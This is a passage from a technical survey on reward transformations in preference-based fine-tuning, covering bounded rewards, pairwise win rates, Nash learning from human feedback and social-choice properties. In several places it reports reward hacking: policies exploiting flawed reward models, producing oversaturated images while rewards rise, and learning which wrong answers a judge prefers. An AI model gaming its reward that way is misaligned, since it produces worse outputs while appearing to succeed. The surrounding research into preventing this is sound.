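### Saturation or smaller gradient variance

A flattened reward could help by reducing the gain from pushing scores into a range where the reward model is unreliable. Or it could help by removing very large rewards, which make the policy's updates erratic and are hard for the critic to predict. The critic is a second network, used in PPO and A2C, that estimates the expected reward so that the policy can learn from the difference between the actual reward and that estimate.

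The best evidence for the first explanation is a comparison between the reward model's preference probabilities and DeepSeek-V3's judgments. Fu and colleagues found that the two agreed well up to a predicted preference of about 0.8 over the reference. Beyond that, the judged win rate fell as the predicted preference rose, so pursuing more reward would make the policy's responses worse even if its gradients contained no noise. The sigmoid reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because its slope is still 64 percent of its maximum at 0.8 and falls below a fifth of the maximum only above 0.95.

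*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tests bounded rewards without training a policy, so gradient variance cannot explain its results. It uses ARGS, which adds a reward model's score to the language model's own score for each candidate token. When the weight on the reward was high, the average reward rose, but GPT-4 rated the responses as good as or better than the comparison responses less than 40 percent of the time. Capping the reward for each token lowered the average reward and raised GPT-4's ratings. But a cap also weakens the reward's overall influence, and uncapped rewards caused no reward hacking when their weight was low. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the reward's smaller scale, as with Minmax.

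Wang and colleagues also combined helpfulness and harmlessness without training a policy, using best-of-n sampling on the combined score with n up to 191. Summing log-sigmoids of the rewards beat the best weighted sum of raw rewards. This supports the logarithm as a way of combining goals, but it is not evidence for transforming a single reward, because best-of-n then depends only on the ranking, which the log-sigmoid preserves.

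The main evidence that smaller variance explains PAR's gains is that they differ between algorithms. The largest gains came with PPO and A2C, which train a critic. GRPO has no critic and divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so very large rewards do less harm. With GRPO, PAR's advantage was small or absent on most models, although the ten-point gain on Llama 3.1 8B suggests that the sigmoid's shape still had some effect. Fu and colleagues' plots also show a smaller and steadier critic loss with PAR than with the raw reward, though the loss is smaller partly because the critic is predicting smaller numbers.

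Fu and colleagues support this explanation with a theorem, but it adds little. It bounds the variance of the return, the discounted sum of rewards, by 1/(1 − γ)² for any reward that stays between −1 and 1, whatever its shape. They set the discount factor γ to 0.999, so the bound is one million.

The logit's poor results with the oracle in the 72-setting comparison are stronger evidence that large rewards can harm training, because there was no flawed reward model to exploit. However, when Fu and colleagues tried to reduce noise in PAR by sampling more reference responses, win rates were similar with anywhere from one to ten. A single reference response may be enough when the reward is bounded, even if it causes trouble with the logit.

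Subtracting r_ref helps only in combination with the transformation. When Wang and colleagues subtracted it without applying the log-sigmoid, the results did not change, as expected. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting r_ref gave worse results than the raw reward, and Fu and colleagues found that σ(r) did much worse than σ(r − r_ref). The zero point of Bradley–Terry rewards is arbitrary and can differ between prompts, so without a reference the curve may flatten at mediocre responses on one prompt, while no response reaches the flat part on another.

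A bounded reward can also stall learning. *SHIFT* (2026) fine-tunes video models with a reward from a classifier, and compares using the classifier's logit with using its sigmoid. The logits were often so far from zero that the sigmoid was close to 0 or 1 for every video in a group, so the differences between videos almost vanished and training barely progressed. The raw logit worked better when combined with a limit on the advantage (the amount by which a video's reward exceeds its group's average), which restrains large updates without flattening the reward. However, the test used no reference video to center the sigmoid.

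### Win rates within a group

Several recent experiments use the results of pairwise comparisons directly instead of a scalar reward. In *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the policy generates eight images for each prompt, a judge model compares every pair, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The images being compared come from the current policy, so μ changes during training. Each comparison counts as 0 or 1, which makes Ψ a step function if the judge always gives the same answer for a given pair.

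After training with this method, the image generator FLUX.1-dev scored 69.46 on a benchmark of how well images match their prompts, up from 61.30 before training. The best model trained on separate scores for each image reached 63.62. The score-trained models also began producing oversaturated or unnaturally dark images while their rewards kept rising. The main comparison changed both the judge and the reward, but in a further test, turning one reward model's own scores into win rates also reduced reward hacking.

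The paper attributes the problem to the normalization in GRPO. If a reward model gives eight similar images almost equal scores, dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences into large advantages. But win rates undergo the same normalization. Whenever eight images have a strict ranking, their normalized win rates run from −1.53 to 1.53, however small the differences in quality. Win rates do change the effect of outliers. If one image scores slightly higher than seven tied ones, its normalized score is 2.65, while the top image in a strict ranking has a normalized win rate of only 1.53. The improvement may also come from judges being more reliable when they compare two images directly.

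*ReinDriveGen* (2026) reports a similar result for generated driving videos. Replacing pairwise rewards with separate scores, with other settings unchanged, gave limited improvement and sometimes produced visible artifacts. The comparison covers only five scenarios and relies on example images.

For language models, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes two alternatives to sampling a separate opponent for each response. The judge can compare all pairs in both orders, which gives each of n responses an average over 2(n − 1) comparisons, or it can compare every response with one shared pivot, which takes far fewer comparisons. If Ψ is the logit and preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the pivot's reward contributes the same amount to every response's score, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average. With separate opponents, their rewards would remain as noise.

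Pairwise rewards do not reliably prevent reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on mathematics problems in which a policy trained on a 0-or-1 reward for pairwise preferences exploited its judge faster than one whose solutions the judge assessed individually. A bounded reward limits how much a single comparison can contribute, but a policy can still raise its win rate by learning which wrong answers the judge prefers.

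## A two-player game with a transformed payoff

In ΨPO, the comparison distribution μ supplies the opponents and does not react to the policy. Replacing μ with a second policy π', chosen to make the first policy's score as low as possible, gives a two-player game:

max over π, min over π', of E[ Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) ]

where y comes from π and y' from π'. The first policy then maximizes the score it can guarantee against any opponent. Together with the opponent's best choice, it forms a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium depends on the preferences, Ψ and the set of possible responses, but no longer on μ.

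### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed this game for language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), with the identity as Ψ. The score is then the probability that π produces the preferred response. Both players have the same options, and one player's win is the other's loss, so the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every other policy.

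Social choice theorists already knew the game's solution as a maximal lottery, a voting rule that may pick its winner at random. It is useful when majority preferences form a cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three groups of raters create a cycle because each has a strong opinion about a different pair of responses. If the groups make up 32.3, 33.85 and 33.85 percent of raters, the solution gives the three responses probabilities of 33.85, 33.85 and 32.3 percent. Without a KL penalty, RLHF puts all the probability on one response, and changing the first group's size by about one percentage point moves it all to another. A KL penalty would also smooth that jump, because the fitted rewards are nearly equal.

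Munos and colleagues also trained summarization models against several kinds of opponent, with the same hyperparameters for each. Training against the fixed starting model is equivalent to ΨPO with the identity as Ψ. In self-play, the opponent is the current policy. In their own algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the starting model. The large language model PaLM 2 Large judged the results.

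| Opponent in training | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| Current policy | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Mixture, 12.5% weight on starting model | 98.2% | 59.8% |

A policy that already beats the starting model 94 percent of the time has little left to gain from training against it, which may explain the poor result in the first row. The comparison with RLHF is weaker evidence, because RLHF used a reward model instead of a preference model and Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately. They say the experiment was not meant to show that one approach is better.

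### Three conditions on Ψ

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask which other transformations keep the good properties of the identity game. They allow any function Ψ from [0, 1] to the real numbers, including decreasing ones, and assume that no two different responses tie.

Some of Shi and colleagues' results concern the Smith set, the smallest nonempty set of responses in which every member beats every response outside the set by majority. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. Otherwise the set contains at least three responses, linked by majority cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* had proved that the identity game's solution never includes a response outside the Smith set. Shi and colleagues found the exact conditions under which this holds for a general Ψ.

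| Property of the solution | Condition, for every t in [0, 1] |
|---|---|
| Picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one | Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) if t < ½, and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) if t ≥ ½ |
| Also mixes responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner | The first condition, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) |
| Stays in the Smith set | The first condition, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) |

Each condition is both necessary and sufficient. The second and third results assume that Ψ is continuous at ½, but the first does not.

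To prove the first result, let y∗ be the Condorcet winner. A player who always produces y∗ scores at least Ψ(½) against any opponent, so the value of the game is at least Ψ(½). Suppose the first player sometimes produces another response. An opponent who always produces y∗ keeps that player's score below Ψ(½), because every other response loses to y∗ by majority. Such a policy cannot be optimal, so the first player must always produce y∗.

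Games with two responses show that the condition is necessary. Suppose A beats B with probability t, and Ψ(t) is below Ψ(½). If the first player chose A, the opponent would play B, but then the first player would do better by switching to B, so A is not an equilibrium choice. If instead Ψ(1 − t) were at least Ψ(½), always producing B would also guarantee Ψ(½), so A could not be the only solution.

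The other two conditions compare the gain from a win with the loss from an equally lopsided defeat. If the gain and loss are equal, the game is symmetric and its value is Ψ(½). If a policy in this game puts some probability outside the Smith set, an opponent can copy only the part inside the set. The copied part breaks even against itself and beats everything outside the set, so the original policy scores less than Ψ(½).

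Checking a particular Ψ only takes a little algebra.

| Ψ(p) | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) | Picks the winner | Mixes without a winner | Stays in the Smith set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| log(p/(1−p)) | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| log p | log( t(1 − t) ), at most 2 log ½ | Yes | No | No |
| p² | t² + (1 − t)², at least ½ | Yes | Yes | No |

For the logit and the logarithm, the results require preferences that are not unanimous.

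A "no" in the table means that the property fails for some preferences. In a matrix from the proof by Shi and colleagues, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.9, and a fourth loses to each of them with probability 0.6. The Smith set contains the first three. Under the identity and the logit, each of these gets a third of the probability, but under the logarithm the fourth gets all of it. The fourth response's payoff is at least log 0.4, or −0.92, against any opponent. Against an opponent who mixes the first three equally, each of those three averages (log 0.9 + log 0.5 + log 0.1)/3, or −1.03. The log 0.1 term lowers this average so much that a response that always loses narrowly scores higher than one that wins as often as it loses.

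The function p² fails in a different way. Suppose three responses form a cycle with majorities of 90 percent, another three form a similar cycle, and every response in the first group beats every response in the second with probability 0.55. In the game with p², the first player puts 26 percent of the probability on the second group. Under p², a lopsided win gains more than an equally lopsided defeat loses, so the first player does better when both players choose from the same cycle. The opponent tries to avoid this, so the first player has to play both cycles.

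Continuity matters because a jump at ½ can make the sums irrelevant. For example, suppose Ψ is −10 for any defeat, 0 for a tie and 1 for any win. A win and a defeat then add up to −9, but Shi and colleagues prove that with such a step function, the solution still mixes responses when there is no winner and stays in the Smith set.

### The cycle with and without a winner

The first three responses in Azar and colleagues' matrix form a cycle, with p(1 ≻ 2) = 0.99 and p(2 ≻ 3) = p(3 ≻ 1) = 0.75. There is no Condorcet winner, and all three are in the Smith set. The exact equilibrium policies are as follows.

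| Ψ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step function (−1, 0, 1) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Identity | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.495 |
| Logit | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.677 |
| Logarithm | 0.320 | 0.105 | 0.574 |

Every Ψ in the table gives all three responses positive probability, but the probabilities differ. The logarithm gives a mixed strategy in this game, though this is not true of every game.

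For the first three rows, the weights follow a simple rule. Let a₁₂ be the payoff when response 1 meets response 2, measured from Ψ(½), and define a₂₃ and a₃₁ in the same way. At equilibrium, response 1 must break even, so its gain from meeting response 2 equals its loss from meeting response 3:

π₂ · a₁₂ = π₃ · a₃₁

Applying the same equation to the other responses shows that each response's weight is proportional to the payoff between the other two. The payoffs a₂₃, a₃₁ and a₁₂ are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.49 under the identity, and 1.10, 1.10 and 4.60 under the logit.

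Response 3 therefore benefits from response 1's near-certain win over response 2. If p(1 ≻ 2) rises to 0.999, the identity's weights barely change, while the logit gives response 3 a probability of 76 percent. As p(1 ≻ 2) approaches 1, that probability approaches 100 percent, because producing response 2 even occasionally risks an enormous loss to response 1. This happens even though three quarters of raters prefer response 2 to response 3. A bounded Ψ avoids this extreme, so the argument about unanimous preferences also applies to the game.

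These preferences are also unlikely to come from a population of consistent raters. Someone with a fixed ranking of the three responses can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so in a population of such people the three probabilities add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.49, so if each rater always gave the same answer to the same comparison, at least 49 percent of raters would need to have cyclic preferences.

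If we add a fourth response that beats each of the others with probability 0.75, it is a Condorcet winner, so the game's solution is to produce it with certainty under the identity, the logit, the logarithm or any other Ψ that satisfies the first condition. This holds even when p(1 ≻ 2) = 0.999, where ΨPO with the logit and a uniform μ switches to response 1. In the game, the opponent has no reason to produce response 2, so response 1 gains nothing from beating it almost every time.

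### Merging groups and adding near-copies

If there is no Condorcet winner, the choice of Ψ still affects how the policy combines groups of raters. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Brandl, Brandt and Seedig study two requirements for voting rules that may randomize. Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups would choose the same mixture, the combined group chooses it too. Composition-consistency requires that adding variants of one response does not change the probabilities of the others, and that the variants share their probability as they would if compared only among themselves. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the maximal lottery, the solution of the identity game, is the only rule that meets both requirements.

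The logit game satisfies composition-consistency but not population-consistency. For example, suppose one group of raters has odds of 4, 2 and 2 for the three majorities in a cycle, and a second group of equal size has odds of 100, 10 and 10. In both groups, the first log-odds are twice each of the other two, so the logit game gives response 3 a probability of 50 percent. Merging the groups averages their preference probabilities, not their log-odds, which lowers response 3's probability to 45 percent. When Ψ is the identity, the payoffs are averages over raters, so a mixture that is unbeatable in both groups is also unbeatable in the combined group.

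The step function loses the same property. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) credits Kreweras with a 1965 version of maximal lotteries based on majorities alone, well before Fishburn's version, which uses the size of the majority.

Composition-consistency covers only exact variants, which compare with every other response in the same way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that adding a near-copy can change a maximal lottery, however close the copy is. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.501, so the game always chooses A. If we then add A', a near-copy that beats A but loses to B, each with probability 0.501, the three responses form a cycle. Each now gets a third of the probability, so B rises from 0 to 33 percent even though every preference is nearly even. Language models produce many near-copies, so the unpenalized game may be less stable in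 practice than its theorems suggest.

Cycles seem to be rare in ordinary elections. Brandl and colleagues cite surveys of real elections in which a Condorcet winner nearly always existed, but also simulations with 15 voters in which the chance of one fell from 98 percent with three alternatives to 59 percent with 50. A language model can produce far more than 50 responses. When a Condorcet winner exists, the game gives it all the probability even if it beats each rival with only 51 percent of the vote, so the game preserves variety only when majorities conflict.

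### Adding a KL penalty

In practice, each player also incurs a penalty of τ times its KL divergence from πref. Munos and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, the identity game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better actions more often but not always. The equilibrium is unique because the penalty makes the first player's objective strictly concave and the opponent's strictly convex, and the same argument works for any Ψ with finite payoffs.

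When Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) is constant, both players use the same policy π at equilibrium. This policy has the same form as the ΨPO solution, except that the score g(y) is averaged over opposing responses drawn from π itself, so π must be the best response to its own output.

With a large τ, the opponent also has to stay near the reference, so the game behaves much like ΨPO with μ = πref. Take the four-response example with p(1 ≻ 2) = 0.999, a logit Ψ and a uniform reference. At τ = 1, the game gives response 4 a probability of 53 percent and response 1 about 21 percent, whereas ΨPO with a uniform μ gives response 4 35 percent and response 1 50 percent. But at τ = 10, response 1 gets slightly more than response 4 in the game, 27.4 against 27.2 percent. The guarantee about Condorcet winners therefore no longer holds under a strong penalty, although the violation here is tiny. Shi and colleagues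 leave the general analysis of penalized games to future work.

Some of the identity's other properties still hold. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) cites a proof by Korkmaz that the KL-penalized equilibrium is still population-consistent. The penalty also reduces the effect of near-copies, since payoff differences of 0.001 hardly change the policy unless τ is similarly small.

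Because the equilibrium policy is the best response to its own output, one way to train is to collect comparisons from the current policy, solve the IPO problem, and repeat. But fully solving each problem can be unstable. In a three-response cycle with 75 percent majorities and a uniform reference, the successive policies spiral away from the equilibrium if τ is below about 0.14. Nash-MD reduces this instability by moving only part of the way each time. After T steps, its KL distance from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), a bound that grows quickly as the penalty weakens. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a simple self-play method, equivalent to IPO on fresh comparisons, also converges, but finds that it may be unstable and adds a stabilizing step.

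### Why the game cannot match a target policy

Some researchers want a model to reproduce the spread of opinion instead of the majority's favorite. Under Bradley–Terry, the usual target is a policy that picks each response y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)). For the earlier responses U, V and W, this policy picks U 84.4 percent of the time, but the solution to the unpenalized game with the identity or the logit always picks U, because U is the Condorcet winner.

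Shi and colleagues prove that for every smooth Ψ, some target that gives every response positive probability is not the unique equilibrium of the game. The theorem covers any payoff that depends smoothly on the ratio of two responses' target probabilities, with a fixed payoff when a response is played against itself. Under Bradley–Terry, that ratio equals the odds of preferring one response to the other, so every smooth Ψ gives a payoff of this kind.

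The proof uses the fact that the target must score the same against every response if it is the only equilibrium. Only payoffs of the form a/x + b can meet this condition for every target, and they do so only if b = c + (n − 1)a, where c is the payoff for a response against itself and n is the number of responses. A fixed Ψ cannot depend on n, so a must be zero. The payoff is then constant, and every policy is an equilibrium.

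If the number of possible responses, n, is known, a suitable payoff exists. One choice is Ψ(p) = 1 − 1/p for two different responses and n − 1 for a response against itself. For a language model, n is the number of possible texts, which is too large and uncertain to use. Shi and colleagues leave open whether a continuous but non-smooth function could work.

A KL penalty avoids the impossibility. When Ψ is the logit and preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the choice of opponents does not affect the solution, so the penalized game has the same solution as RLHF. At τ = 1, that solution is exactly the target if the reference is uniform. With any other reference, it is the target multiplied by the reference probabilities and renormalized.

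### How much average utility each method can lose

Picking a Condorcet winner can still be bad for users on average if a small majority gains little and the minority loses a lot. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers y to y' with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))). Here β is how reliably users choose the response with the higher utility, not the regularization strength. Distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility, assuming unlimited comparisons.

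| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity game | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about β and order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

These are the rates for large β. The exact value for the identity game is

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

If a user prefers a response of utility 0 to one of utility 1 only 1 percent of the time, β is about 4.6 and the distortion is 2.34. The identity game then achieves at least 43 percent of the best possible average utility. For RLHF without a KL limit, the proven upper bound on distortion is the square of 2.34, about 5.5, which guarantees only 18 percent.

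No method can guarantee less distortion than the identity game if each user provides only one comparison. For example, suppose β is 4.6 and 18.7 percent of users get a utility of 1 from response a and nothing from the others. The remaining users get nothing from a and 0.1 from every other response. The average utility is then 0.187 for a and 0.081 for each of the others, but raters split evenly on every pair because the sigmoid flattens, which makes a strong preference count for too little. No method can therefore tell from the comparisons which response is a.

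The proof of the upper bound is almost as short. On the relevant range, the sigmoid lies between straight lines, so that

p(y ≻ y') − ½ ≤ β · ( L·U(y) − ℓ·U(y') )

where U is average utility, L = ¼ is the sigmoid's slope at zero, and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β is its average slope from 0 to β. The equilibrium policy does not lose to any allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Averaging the inequality over their responses therefore gives a right-hand side of at least zero, which makes the ratio of utilities at most L/ℓ. The argument relies on the payoff being an average over users. The logit of a population's preference probability is not such an average, so the proof does not carry over to the logit game.

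The much larger loss for RLHF arises when the comparison data differ greatly from what the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, a, b and c, and β = 10. Two users in 10,000 give b a utility of 1 and give a and c 0. Everyone else gives c a utility of 1, a 0.1 and b 0. The average utility of a is therefore about 500 times that of b, and a wins about 73 percent of comparisons between them. Both lose to c almost every time, but because a few users prefer b, b wins against c slightly more often than a does. If c appears in the comparisons 30,000 times as often as a or b, the fitted reward is higher for b than for a.

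This would not matter if the policy could choose c. But if the reference almost never produces c, a KL limit of log 2 effectively leaves a choice between a and b, and RLHF chooses b. ΨPO with the identity and the same μ would make the same mistake, since it also ranks responses by average win rate. The identity game avoids it because its opponent must also stay near the reference, so the game compares a and b with each other. The advantage comes from changing the opponent while keeping Ψ the same.

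Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded for any fixed β if the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently. When μ equals the reference policy, which is closer to common practice, they know only that distortion can reach about β, and they leave open whether it can be much worse.

The guarantee for the identity game also holds with a KL penalty instead of a KL limit, but it then compares the trained policy only with policies no further from the reference. A large τ makes the guarantee easy to meet because it keeps the trained policy close to the reference. A method that always returned the reference policy would meet it, since the reference would be the only policy in the comparison.

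### Errors in the preference model

In practice, the payoffs come from a preference model trained to estimate p. Munos and colleagues argue that such a model depends less than a reward model does on which responses the developer compared, because it takes both responses as input and does not have to reduce each to a single number. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the estimate of p is the same for any μ that covers all the pairs, but with limited data it may still be poor for rarely compared pairs.

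An error in the estimated preferences acts like another transformation of the true ones, so the conditions on Ψ also show which errors are harmless. Finding a Condorcet winner only requires the preference model to put each pair on the correct side of ½ in both orders and to return exactly ½ when a response is compared with itself. Staying in the Smith set also requires the estimates for the two orders to add up to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not guarantee this.

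A judge that favors whichever response comes first can violate both requirements. Suppose 52 percent of raters prefer A to B, and the judge adds 5 percentage points to the first response. It estimates 0.57 for A against B and 0.53 for B against A. If the developer sets each response's score against itself to 0.5, the identity game gives A 30 percent of the probability and B 70 percent. Running the judge in both orders fixes this, because the average of 0.57 and 1 − 0.53 is 0.52, and the game then chooses A. Scoring each response against itself at 0.55, with the same bias, would also work, because adding a constant to every payoff does not change the equilibrium.
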